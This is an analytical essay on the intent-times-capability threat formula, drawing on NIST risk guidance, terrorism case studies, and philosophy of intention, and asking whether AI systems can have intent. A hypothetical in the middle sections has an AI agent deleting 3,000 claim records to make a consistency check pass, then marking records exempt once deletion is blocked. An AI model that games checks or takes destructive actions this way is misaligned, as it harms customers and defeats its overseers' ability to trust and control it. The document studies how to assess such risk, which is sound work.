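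DHS also classifies hazards by their cause. An intentional hazard comes from "a deliberate action or a planned course of action", and an accidental hazard comes from "negligence, error, or unintended failure". Some harms fit both descriptions. A driver who runs a red light to save time and hits a cyclist acted deliberately but did not mean to hit anyone. The lexicon's example of an intentional hazard is a cyberattack, where the attacker usually intends both the action and the harm, so the example doesn't show whether intending the action alone is enough.

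### NIST's procedure for harm without intent

The clearest official rule for harm that nobody intends is in the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed it with the Defense Department, a government committee on the security of national security systems, and the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. The guide covers risks to organizations from their computer systems. Private companies may use it, and it applies to national security systems only if the responsible officials approve.

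NIST defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, so the definition doesn't require intent. It also separates the event from its source. A server can go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. The event is the same each time, but the assessor scores adversaries one way and all other sources another.

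| Type of source | What it includes | What the assessor scores |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Individuals, groups, organizations or states that seek to exploit an organization's dependence on computers | Capability, intent and targeting |
| Accidental | Mistakes that people make in their everyday work | Range of effects |
| Structural | Failures of equipment, environmental controls or software through aging, depleted resources or unexpected operating conditions | Range of effects |
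| Environmental | Disasters and infrastructure failures outside the organization's control | Range of effects |

NIST lists bombing as an environmental source, alongside fires and floods. A bombing is intentional, but a company whose data center is bombed has about as much control over it as over an earthquake. An event can therefore go on the non-adversarial track even when someone intended it.

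A NIST assessment has six tasks, beginning with identifying and scoring threat sources. Each score has five bands, from very low to very high, and an assessor can also use a scale of 0 to 100. An adversary's capability score covers expertise, resources and opportunities, so NIST has no separate score for opportunity. The intent score depends on how much damage the adversary seeks to do and how much it cares about being detected. The targeting score ranges from attackers who may have no particular victim in mind to those who study one organization and pursue it persistently. For accidental, structural and environmental sources, the assessor gives a single score for the range of effects, from minimal to sweeping.

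On this scale, even a zero for intent describes a hostile adversary, unlike a zero in the threat formula. The lowest band, from 0 to 4, is for an adversary who "seeks to usurp, disrupt, or deface" the organization's systems without worrying about detection. The scale does not cover actors with no hostile aim. If such an actor can still do harm, the assessor treats it as an accidental, structural or environmental source, and the risk can be as high as for any attacker.

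In the second task, the assessor lists the events that each source could cause. The third is to find vulnerabilities and what NIST calls predisposing conditions, such as a building's location on a flood plain. The fourth is to estimate how likely each event is to begin and how likely it is to do harm once it has begun. The two tracks differ in how they estimate the first likelihood. NIST does not expect an attack from adversaries who know they lack the capability for it, do not expect to achieve their objectives, or are not targeting the organization. All three tests concern what an adversary knows, expects or wants. For an accident or a storm, the assessor relies on historical evidence and other data. The fifth task is to estimate the impact, and the sixth is to combine impact and likelihood into a level of risk.

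NIST lets organizations choose how to combine the likelihood that an event will begin with the likelihood that it will then do harm, rather than telling them to multiply the two. If an event scores 2 out of 10 on the first and 8 on the second, an organization could use the higher score, the lower score, or a weighted average, which is 5 if the weights are equal. It could also use the first score alone, assuming that anything that begins will do harm, or the second alone, assuming that adversaries will attempt whatever could work. That last option is the wartime method of capabilities, with intent set at its maximum. Under some of these rules, a source with no chance of attacking could still get a high score, so the choice of rule can matter more than any single estimate.

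### One deletion on two tracks

Suppose an insurance company runs an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own by operating other software. Its nightly task is to make sure no claim records fail a consistency check. For ten months it does this mostly by correcting the faulty records. One night it corrects some of them and deletes the remaining 3,000, and the check passes. No outsider has tampered with the agent, and nobody told it to delete anything. It can delete records because an administrator gave it the same permissions as the claims staff.

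An assessor who treats the agent as an adversary first has to stretch the category, because the listed adversaries are individuals, groups, organizations and states. The nearest entry is the privileged insider. The assessor can score capability fairly easily by testing the agent and listing its permissions. Targeting is easy to establish but not very informative, because the company itself put the agent to work on its records.

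Assessing intent takes much more work. The assessor has to find out whether the agent was trying to destroy records or deleted them only to pass a check. Running copies of the agent on test data with different instructions could help distinguish the two. If the copies delete records only when that makes the check pass, deletion was probably a means of passing it. The assessor also has to look for concealment, such as an edited log, because an adversary who tries to avoid detection generally scores higher for intent on NIST's scale. But an agent that openly destroys critical records could get a low score, or none if the assessor decides that it was not seeking disruption.

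On the adversarial track, assessors must also forecast what the agent will do when the company responds. NIST tells them to consider deterrence and threat shifting when they estimate whether an adversary will act. If the company takes away the agent's permission to delete records, the agent might mark the faulty ones as exempt from the check or move them somewhere the check doesn't cover.

On the non-adversarial track, the assessor doesn't need to know what the agent was steering toward, but still has to choose a type of source. "Accidental" suits the administrator, since NIST's list of accidents includes giving a user too many privileges by mistake. "Structural" covers software failure, but NIST means failures caused by aging, depleted resources or conditions beyond the software's expected limits, and this agent was running normally. Under either type, the score depends on how many systems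 the deletion affected and whether any were critical. If the claims database is critical, the range of effects is at least moderate, because the two lowest bands are for events that involve no critical resources.

The company can then estimate likelihood from the logs. Suppose the agent also deleted a few records on two earlier nights, which makes 3 nights out of 300. That 1 percent estimates the agent's propensity, meaning how often it acts in a given way when the situation allows it, whatever the inner cause. If the rate stays the same and the nights are independent, the chance of at least one more deletion in the next 100 nights is about 63 percent. The estimate stops being reliable if the company changes the model, the task or the permissions.

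The rest of the assessment is much the same on both tracks. The vulnerabilities are that the agent could delete records without a person's approval and that nobody was watching for it. The impact is 3,000 lost claims and the resulting delays and complaints. Both assessors would probably recommend first taking away the agent's permission to delete records.

They could disagree about whether that step has worked. Suppose the agent starts marking faulty records as exempt instead of deleting them. An assessor who counts deletions sees the rate fall from 1 percent to zero and lowers the risk estimate, while customers with faulty records still go unpaid. An assessor who had treated the agent as an adversary would have been looking for other ways it could get the same result. But if a bug in a database tool the agent used caused the deletions, time spent studying the agent's aims is wasted, and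 an ordinary test of the tool would have found the cause.

The NIST guide allows both. Several sources can contribute to one event, so the assessor can record the administrator's mistake on one track and the agent on the other. Organizations may also adapt the scales to their needs. However, the guide has no ready-made scale for a source that adapts as an adversary does but has no known hostile aim. The insurance company would have to write its own, based on what the agent tends to bring about and how often it finds another way when the company blocks the first.

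## How well has the formula worked on human adversaries?

Intelligence agencies have often been right that a group was hostile and dangerous but still failed to foresee its attack. Vandepeer tested the formula against three attacks between 2001 and 2005 that killed many American, Australian and British citizens. Official inquiries later published much of what the agencies had known, so we can compare their estimates of intent and capability with what happened.

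### Three attacks

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four aircraft and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. American intelligence had assessed the group's intent and capability well before the attacks. Al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, had publicly authorized the killing of Americans anywhere in the world, and the group had bombed two US embassies in 1998 and a US warship in 2000. A joint inquiry by two congressional committees found that the agencies had repeatedly warned that al-Qaeda had the capability and intention to threaten thousands of American lives, and that it wanted to strike inside the United States.

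Those warnings did not specify where or how the attack would come, or who would carry it out. Most analysts expected an attack overseas. In seven years the agencies had produced at least twelve reports on aircraft as possible weapons, but they never assessed how likely terrorists were to use them. The CIA's counterterrorism center had done strategic analysis of only one terrorist tactic, the use of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The hijackers needed box cutters, some flying lessons and, by the FBI's estimate, $175,000 to $250,000. A former FBI director put al-Qaeda's strength at between 10,000 and 25,000, but that total was little help in assessing a plot that needed nineteen people. The agencies had not linked sixteen of the nineteen to al-Qaeda or any similar group. An analyst could have given al-Qaeda the top score for both intent and capability and still had no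 reason to look at any of those sixteen.

On October 12, 2002, Jemaah Islamiyah, an Islamist group active across Southeast Asia, bombed a bar and the street outside a nightclub in Bali, killing 202 people, 88 of them Australian. Australian agencies had learned from arrests in Singapore only ten months earlier that the group was a terrorist organization. In September 2002, Australia's Defence Intelligence Organisation noted that the group had attacked local targets but never Western ones. Its director later told a Senate inquiry that the agency had underestimated both the group's capability and its intent.

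Even so, Australia's official threat level for Indonesia was already high. ASIO had raised it in September 2001, before the agency knew what Jemaah Islamiyah was, partly because Indonesian media were publicizing attacks on mosques in Australia. ASIO's written criteria included only an organization's intent and capability, so the agency reached a better answer by going beyond them.

But that rating covered all of Indonesia. About three in four Australians who traveled there went to Bali, more than 20,000 a month in the half year before the bombings, and no agency used those figures. When senators asked ASIO's director-general, Dennis Richardson, whether this would lead the agency to pay particular attention to Bali, he said no, because counterterrorism meant finding the few people who might attack. The committee disagreed, concluding that Bali's crowds and nightclubs, together with terrorists'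 known interest in such targets, should have drawn particular attention to it. This is the thesis's best evidence against the formula. No agency had intelligence that pointed to the plot, but the tourist numbers were public, and the formula leaves them out because they measure neither intent nor capability.

On July 7, 2005, four British citizens blew themselves up on public transport in London, killing 52 other people. Two months earlier, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which set Britain's threat level from estimates of intent and capability, had lowered it from "severe (general)" to "substantial." The center had found no group with both the current intent and the capability to attack the country, according to a leaked assessment that *The New York Times* reported on after the bombings.

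MI5 had come across two of the bombers, Mohammad Sidique Khan and Shehzad Tanweer, when they met a man it was watching because of a different bomb plot. It heard them discuss fraud and the success of the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, but no attack plan of their own, so it gave priority to other suspects. By then MI5 had about 800 primary targets, up from 250 in late 2001. According to a 2004 assessment, it could give reasonable coverage to only 6 percent of the threat it had identified.

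The London bombers had both intent and capability, so the formula would have given the right answer with the true values. But analysts can score only the groups they know about, and leaving out an unidentified group has the same effect on a national threat level as scoring it zero.

Vandepeer concludes from these cases that the model is too simple for non-state threats, but they better support a narrower conclusion. All three attacks succeeded, so they can't show how often the same method helped agencies stop others. A British parliamentary committee counted twelve potential mass-casualty attacks that the authorities had disrupted since 2000. In London, the main problem was missing information about four people, and adding a third or fourth factor to the model would not have supplied it.

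Another criticism is that agencies tend to infer intent and capability from the most recent attack. Six days after the Bali bombings, the Defence Intelligence Organisation wrote that the attack showed an intent and capability to cause high civilian casualties. A month earlier, the same reasoning had pointed to attacks on local targets. A group may also be less capable just after a large attack than before it, because a suicide bombing kills trained members and prompts the other side to tighten security. And an individual's intent can change at the last moment. One of the five men who carried bombs in London two weeks after the July 7 bombings reportedly abandoned his in a bin.

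### Starting from the target, the surroundings or the group

The thesis examines three alternatives to starting with a known attacker. One, the vulnerability approach, starts with the people and places that someone might attack. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at the RAND Corporation, thought American analysts turned to it after September 2001 because terrorists' intentions and capabilities were so hard to assess. This approach would have drawn attention to Bali as a possible target. Its weakness is that the list of targets has no natural end. Jenkins's list runs from refineries and reservoirs to shopping malls and "any place people gather," and a government that protects everything on it has not set any priorities.

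An environmental approach looks at conditions in a region over time, such as how easily people and explosives cross its borders and whether the police are able and willing to act against extremists. ASIO was using this approach informally when it raised the threat level for Indonesia. The approach can give warning before anyone has identified a group, and it suggests remedies, such as better border controls, that work even against unknown groups. But Brynjar Lia, a Norwegian historian of terrorism, acknowledges that an approach based on broad trends misses short-term shifts and local variations. It could have shown that Indonesia was becoming more dangerous, but not that the danger was greater in October than in August.

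The situational approach comes from social psychology and asks how groups and institutions lead people to do things they would not do alone. Vandepeer relies here on Philip Zimbardo, who ran the Stanford prison experiment and argued that people become more willing to harm others when they feel anonymous and an authority or ideology gives them permission. An agency could then look for settings where people are likely to form violent intentions, before those intentions appear. But most people in those settings never attack anyone, so the approach would flag far too many of them. Its evidence has also weakened since 2011. In a 2019 paper, Thibault Le Texier used the experiment's archives to show that the experimenters had coached the guards.

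Vandepeer would combine all three with intent and capability. That would give a fuller picture, but Vandepeer doesn't say in the thesis how much weight each part should have when they conflict. Övet (2020) largely accepts Vandepeer's critique in the Turkish article *Terörizm Kaynaklı Tehditlerde İstihbarat Kurumlarının Tehdit Değerlendirmesi*, but asks how many factors an analyst can add before the model becomes less useful, and still treats intent and capability as the main ones.

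### Events that nobody planned

The attackers discussed so far all had a plan that a good enough spy could have discovered. The intelligence scholar Glen Segell, whose work Vandepeer reports, lists upheavals for which no such plan existed, including the French Revolution, the coups that followed decolonization and the end of the Soviet Union. He argues that looking for intent and capability gave no warning of these events because no state was building up forces and there was no political hierarchy whose intentions anyone could observe.

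The Soviet collapse shows the problem with focusing on intent, even when there is a leader to study. In 2001, the private intelligence company Stratfor argued that the CIA had focused so heavily on what Mikhail Gorbachev wanted that it missed what was happening to the country. Gorbachev did not intend the Soviet Union to fall apart, so even a perfect account of his aims would have done little to help predict the collapse.

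In a 2003 article on decision-making in IBM's research journal, Cynthia Kurtz and David Snowden questioned the assumption that whatever a state does, it does deliberately. The method depends on this assumption, which they called "intentional capability." If a warship enters a neighbor's waters, an analyst who makes the assumption asks what the navy was trying to achieve. Kurtz and Snowden would have the analyst ask what the ship's presence means, which leaves room for a broken compass or a captain who misread the orders. The drawback is that a state testing its neighbor's defenses would want the neighbor to treat an intrusion as an accident.

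None of this shows that the formula is wrong about deliberate threats. A revolution abroad, like an accidental missile launch, can damage a country's interests without anyone intending to harm it. In both cases the correct intent score is zero, but the danger remains.

### Why analysts still use it

Segell partly defends the formula in explaining why it has survived. Segell argues that it has worked well for conflicts between states and that it suits intelligence agencies, which often lose staff. A new analyst can learn in an afternoon to ask what an adversary wants and what it can do, and then start collecting information. Vandepeer replies that the method persists because it is the only one that agencies teach. Both explanations can be true. Being easy to teach helps agencies with high turnover, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate.

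The claim that the formula works for states also needs qualifying. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, American and British intelligence agencies concluded that it was preparing a large-scale attack, and their governments said so publicly while many others doubted it. The agencies were right about intent. American officials also expected Russian forces to take Kyiv within days, but by early April those forces had withdrawn from the area around the city. Scott Berrier, who then headed the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told a Senate committee in March 2022 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight, which he called a bad assessment on his part.

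Burt's view, that capabilities are easier to assess than intent because they are more concrete, did not hold in this case. Analysts could count Russian tanks from satellite images, but they misjudged how well the Russian army would use them and how hard the Ukrainians would resist, which the images could not show. In Smith's terms from 1956, they estimated Russia's gross capability well and its net capability poorly.

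French intelligence made the opposite mistake. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French defense staff, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the services had expected conquering Ukraine to be enormously costly, and so had thought Russia would choose another option. Their estimate of Russia's capability was closer to the truth, but they were wrong about its intent. An actor decides whether to attack based on what it believes it can do, so a government that overrates its own army may start a war that a better-informed one would avoid.

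The war also shows a weakness in interpreting capability as the chance of success. By that measure, Russia's poor performance means that the threat to Kyiv was smaller than analysts had thought. That is true of the threat of conquest, but the failed attempt still killed thousands of people. An estimate of expected harm has to include the harm from failed attacks.

### What multiplying takes for granted

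The most technical criticism concerns the longer formula used in homeland security, risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) still uses it as a framework. Louis Anthony Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that methods built on this formula can misdirect the spending they are supposed to guide. The arithmetic behind his criticism applies equally to intent times capability.

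One problem with the formula is that multiplying ranked scores can put threats in an arbitrary order. Suppose an agency rates intent and capability from 1 to 5, where the numbers show only which level is higher. Group A scores 2 for intent and 5 for capability, and Group B scores 3 for both. The products are 10 and 9, so A looks like the bigger threat. But any labels in the same order would be equally valid, so the agency could have numbered its five levels 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. A would then score 12 (2 × 6) and B would score 16 (4 × 4), which reverses the ranking even though neither group has changed.

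Real quantities, such as probabilities, don't have this problem. The rule about zero doesn't either, provided that the lowest level means none at all and is labeled 0. On a scale that starts at 1, a heavily armed ally scores at least 5 (1 × 5), while a hostile but weak group with 2 for each factor scores 4.

The other problem is that intent and capability can depend on each other. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a state intends to attack and an even chance that it can. Each factor is either 0 or 1, so each has an average of 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives a threat of 0.25. But the product is 1 only when the state has both intent and capability, and the chance of that depends on how the two are related.

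| Relation between intent and capability | Chance that both are 1 | Expected product |
|---|---|---|
| They always coincide | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| They are independent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| They never coincide | 0 | 0 |

Intent and capability would always coincide if states built invasion forces only when they planned to invade, and would never coincide if the only supplier of modern weapons sold them only to states with no wish to attack. The expected product of the two factors is the product of their averages plus their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Multiplying the averages leaves out the covariance, which is 0.25, 0 and −0.25 in the three rows. The error comes from estimating each factor separately, under uncertainty, and then multiplying the estimates. An analyst who knows both values for a particular state can multiply them safely.

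Cox also pointed out that ignoring these correlations can reverse a ranking. For the state whose intent and capability always coincide, multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the correct figure is 0.5. For a second state, whose intent and capability are independent and each average 0.6, multiplying the averages gives the correct figure, 0.36. An analyst who multiplied averages would therefore rank the second state as the greater threat, when the first is.

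The defender's choices are another source of dependence. Haimes (2011) argued in *On the Complex Quantification of Risk* that a terrorist threat to a system and the system's condition depend on each other. Suppose a successful attack would cost $100 million at a port and $80 million at a power station, and an attack on either would succeed half the time. An attacker who wants to do the most damage will choose the port, where the expected loss is $50 million. The government has two teams of guards, and each lowers an attack's chance of success by 20 percentage points wherever it is posted.

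If we assume the attacker will always target the port, both teams should go there, which would cut the expected loss to $10 million. But an attacker who sees the guards will switch to the power station, where the expected loss is $40 million. With one team at each site, the expected losses are $30 million at the port and $24 million at the power station. The attacker goes back to the port, and the government has cut its expected loss to $30 million, the best it can do with two teams.

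This is a small example of the method Cox recommended. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes a passage in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense and then chooses a defense accordingly. The method handles adaptation better than a fixed threat score, but it needs more information about intent, because the defender must know what the attacker is trying to maximize. An attacker who cared more about publicity than money might prefer the power station from the start.

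Citing Cox, the National Academies review of the Department of Homeland Security warned that pitfalls in risk analysis tools are sometimes minor and sometimes serious enough to invalidate the results. It urged the department to develop its own expertise rather than let contractors direct such work. The objections matter most when an agency publishes a number and someone uses it to set a budget, and less for most analysts, who use intent and capability only as headings.

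### Planning when nobody knows the intent

Some planners avoid estimating intent at all. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism coordinator, told the congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks that "you can look at capabilities rather than intent, because intent changes." The US Defense Department adopted a similar approach to long-term planning in its September 2001 *Quadrennial Defense Review*, a report on strategy and forces that the law required every four years. The review announced a shift from "threat-based" to "capabilities-based" planning, which would focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who the adversary was or where the war would be.

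The reasoning is sound for decisions that take a long time to carry out. It extends Bernis's method of capabilities from a day's battle to a generation. A new warship, for example, can take a decade to design and build and may then serve for thirty years. Nobody in 2001 could say which governments would be hostile in 2035, but planners could predict with some confidence that more countries would have accurate missiles and that ships would need protection from them.

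Critics say that planning on capability alone exaggerates threats, because it amounts to assuming that everyone is hostile. Övet describes the Cold War superpowers as basing their security calculations only on each other's forces, and so keeping each other insecure. Planners also have no obvious point at which to stop buying weapons, because they can always imagine an adversary with slightly better ones.

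The defense of capabilities-based planning is that it doesn't estimate threat. Planners use it to decide what a country's forces should be able to do, and they can prepare for accurate missiles without claiming that anyone plans to fire them. That defense is fair as long as readers keep the distinction in mind, which is hard when the plans are also an argument for a larger budget.

In practice, planners still judge intent when they choose whose capabilities to prepare for. Betts, quoted by Övet, pointed out that Britain and France have enough nuclear weapons to destroy dozens of American cities, and that Washington spends no time worrying about it. A planner who ignored intent would have to treat those weapons like Russia's. The 2001 review also judged intent when it stated that the September attacks showed that terrorist groups had both the motivation and the capability to devastate American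 territory. Vandepeer objects that this draws a conclusion about terrorist groups in general from what one of them had done.

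## What would have to be true of an AI system for it to have intent?

American planners can ignore British and French nuclear weapons because they judge that neither country intends to use them against the United States. In Britain's case, this could mean that it would not attack in any likely circumstances, that nobody in its government has a plan to attack, or that the government bears Americans no ill will. All three are true of Britain, so planners don't need to say which one they mean, but with an AI system, one can be true while the others are false.

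### Expected action, plan and hostility

Jervis used "intention" for what a state would do in a range of possible circumstances. In this sense, intent is a conditional forecast, for example that a state would send troops if its neighbor's government collapsed. The state need not have a plan to do so, and its leaders may not know how they would act. The evidence for such a forecast is the state's behavior. JISS, an Israeli security think tank, advises analysts to start with observable actions that are costly and hard to reverse, such as military deployments, before guessing what an adversary is thinking.

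Testers can go much further with an AI system, because they can run copies of it thousands of times under different conditions and count what it does. These counts measure a propensity, such as the insurance company's agent deleting records on 1 percent of nights. But a badly maintained tank also has a propensity to leak, so expected action alone can't distinguish an adversary from a hazard. It may still be all a forecaster needs.

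The philosopher Michael Bratman described intentions as parts of plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). A person can want to visit Boston and also want to stay home, but someone who intends to fly there on Friday has to work out how to reach the airport, turns down a lunch that would clash with the flight, and doesn't reconsider the trip every morning. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly distinguishes an AI agent's desires, which describe states it may prefer, from its intentions, which commit it to a course of action.

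The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized this idea in 1990 as choice with commitment. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists functions of intention taken from Bratman. An intention gives the agent a problem to solve and limits which other intentions it can adopt, and the agent tracks whether its attempts succeed. The agent need not intend every side effect it expects. Cohen and Levesque also set out when a change in beliefs permits an agent to drop a goal, as *Proactive AI* (2026) notes. An agent that keeps searching for a file after learning that the file no longer exists is stuck rather than committed.

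To test whether a system has a plan, a tester can block one route to the suspected goal, see whether the system looks for another, and check whether it stops once it reaches the goal. Evidence from inside the system would also help. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) starts from Bratman's definition and looks for an internal state of a language model that corresponds to a sub-goal and stays the same when the surface details of a coding task change. If removing such a state stopped the behavior, that would be better evidence of a plan than behavior alone.

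Hostility means wanting the victim to be worse off. The best evidence of it is that an actor gives something up to do harm that brings it no other benefit. A navy that shells a port in order to capture it has a reason to stop when the port surrenders, but a navy that hates the inhabitants might not. Yarhi-Milo separates a state's intentions from its motives, and hostility is a motive. Two states can both intend to seize a province, one because it despises the people there and the other because it fears an attack from that direction.

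| Sense of intent | Claim about the actor | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected action | It would do this in these circumstances | How often it does so when the circumstances arise | A state that would send troops if its neighbor collapsed, but has made no plans |
| Plan | It has settled on a goal and arranges other choices around it | It finds new routes, rules out conflicting options and stops when it succeeds | A state set on damming a river, though its neighbor will lose water |
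| Hostility | It wants the victim to be worse off | It pays a cost to do harm that brings no other benefit | An exile group that hates a government but has no plans |

Defense analysts often don't specify which sense of intent they mean. Air University's *From the Mind to the Feet* (2011), a collection of essays for American military and civilian planners, defines intent as a determination to act in a certain way for a certain purpose. This is closest to intent as a plan. According to its introduction, there is no accepted method for measuring intent.

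Multiplying intent by capability means that zero intent gives zero threat, which is right only if harm can't happen without intent. Whether that is true depends on what "intent" means. If it means expected action, the rule holds, because an actor that would do no harm in any circumstances that might arise poses no threat. If it means hostility, the rule fails, because a dam can dry up a neighbor's fields whether or not its builders dislike the neighbor. If it means having a plan, the rule doesn't quite hold, because an actor with no plan today may improvise an attack tomorrow. An analyst who rates an AI system's intent as zero because they found no hatred in it is therefore using the wrong sense of the word.

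### Acting for a reason

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished three uses of the word: having an intention for the future, acting with a further intention, and acting intentionally. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) observes that a theory of intention has to reconcile the three because we use one concept for all of them. Anscombe did so with the question "Why?" She held that an action is intentional if that question applies to it in the sense that asks for a reason.

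In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump. He is working the pump to fill a house's water supply, which someone has poisoned, and he is filling the supply to kill the people inside. The pump also clicks, but if someone asks the man why he is making that noise, he can say that he hadn't noticed it. The same arm movement is therefore intentional under some descriptions and not under others.

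If we ask an AI agent why it deleted 3,000 claim records, it may well reply that it wanted the consistency check to pass. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that if humans produced outputs like a language model's, we would assume they were acting on beliefs and desires, and asks whether the same is true of the model. The inference is weaker for the model because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it would produce a humanlike explanation whether or not the explanation matched the process that led to the deletion. Anscombe thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, and we have no reason to assume that a model's reports about itself are as reliable.

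The insurance company could also test the agent without relying on its reply, by running copies with different instructions and comparing what they do. This turns Anscombe's question into one about behavior, which a tester can investigate even if the system can't explain itself.

### Goals as a way of predicting

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, proposed a more permissive standard, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We can predict what a chess computer will do from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a sensible move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. If taking this stance lets us reliably predict a system's behavior, then on Dennett's view the system has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

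The usual objection is that this counts too many things as having intent, since a thermostat could be said to want the room at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple case but excluded a lectern, because saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing that we couldn't already predict from knowing it is heavy.

We can test whether an agent has a goal by comparing predictions based on that goal with predictions based on a simpler description. The insurance company's agent could be described as deleting records when a check fails, or as trying to get checks to pass. If the company blocks deletion, only the second description predicts that the agent will try another way. If that description keeps making better predictions in new situations, the agent meets Dennett's standard for having that goal.

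Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that on such views even very simple creatures can have attitudes without being conscious or intelligent. In an early test of this idea, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how well an inferred belief predicts a model's outputs. They found that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and that inferred beliefs generally predict outputs better in more capable models. This supports the half of the case for intent that concerns beliefs, but a system could have stable beliefs without stable goals.

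Language models are also inconsistent, and may give conflicting answers to different users or to the same question worded differently. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) acknowledges this but still finds good reasons to treat many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. It defines beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations of how things are to be, and it treats whether AI systems have them as a largely empirical question.

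In a threat assessment, inconsistent behavior mostly affects what analysts should assess. A model may steadily pursue a goal under one set of instructions and show no sign of it under another. The intent then belongs to the model running with the first set of instructions, and analysts who assess the model alone could miss it.

### Does real intention need a conscious mind?

Many people would say that all this shows only that a system behaves as if it had intentions. John Searle made the classic argument for this view in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. The person's answers seem fluent to people outside, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that any meaning in a computer's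 output comes from the people who use it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have the right kind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency that people sometimes attribute to them.

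Others think that most theories of mind support the opposite conclusion. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of accounts of belief and desire allow language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, to have both. The clearest exception is psychofunctionalism, because it defines mental states by the internal workings of human psychology, and language agents are built very differently. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models meet key conditions in several theories of what it takes to represent the world, but they treat dispositions to act as a separate requirement.

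Analysts can assess a threat without settling this dispute. Suppose Searle is right, and the people outside have connected the room to a missile launcher that fires on commands in Chinese. If the person inside passes out the characters for "launch," the missile launches, even though nobody in the room understood the order. Consciousness matters to a forecast only if conscious and unconscious systems would behave differently, and analysts could then look for that difference.

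Searle's view matters more for blame, because it seems pointless to condemn something that can't understand what it did. A skeptic can insist on reserving "intent" for conscious beings, but then the threat formula needs another term in its place, or it will assign zero threat to systems that are plainly dangerous.

### States don't have a single mind either

People have always used the formula to attribute intent to things without minds. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organized group, such as a company or a state, can be an agent in its own right if it forms a view of the world, has goals and acts on them. They also showed why we can't always find the group's view by adding up its members' views.

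Suppose a cabinet of three ministers agrees to attack a neighbor only if the neighbor's army is weak and its allies will stay out.

| | Is the army weak? | Will the allies stay out? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each minister's are consistent. If the cabinet votes on the two questions of fact and acts on the results, it will attack, although two of the three ministers think it shouldn't. If it votes directly on whether to attack, it won't. Someone who knew what all three ministers thought would still need to know the voting procedure to say what the state intends.

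*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) notes that corporations can be convicted of crimes even though they have no minds, because the law attributes intent to them.

These cases show that an actor can have intent without having a single, unified conscious mind, but not that it can have intent when no conscious minds are involved. Ministers and company directors are conscious, and someone who shares Searle's view can say that the intent of a state or company derives from theirs. A trained neural network has no members from whom its intent could derive. Still, analysts estimated Soviet intentions from what the Soviet government did, said and built. Analysts could use the same kinds of evidence for an AI system, though they would have to treat what it says with at least as much suspicion.

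### A counterfactual test

Two formal definitions make Anscombe's question precise enough to calculate with. Both define intent by what an agent would do if an outcome no longer depended on its action.

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) begin with a rough definition of intent, in which an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

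The rough version goes wrong when an agent has two sufficient reasons. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and gains 50 units of utility from each death. (We can ignore the risk of jail.) If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. On the rough version, he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look at sets of outcomes. An agent that does *a* intends to affect an outcome *O* if *O* belongs to some set *S* for which

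EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *S* fixed as *a* would have left it)

and no smaller part of *S* will do. EU is expected utility, and *a′* is the best action in a chosen set of alternatives. In other words, once the agent is guaranteed everything in *S*, some alternative is at least as good as what it actually did. Planting the bomb is worth 100 to Louis. Not planting it is worth 50 if one death is guaranteed and 100 if both are, so the smallest set that works contains both deaths, and Louis intends to affect both. If he cared only about Rufus, the set would contain only Rufus's death.

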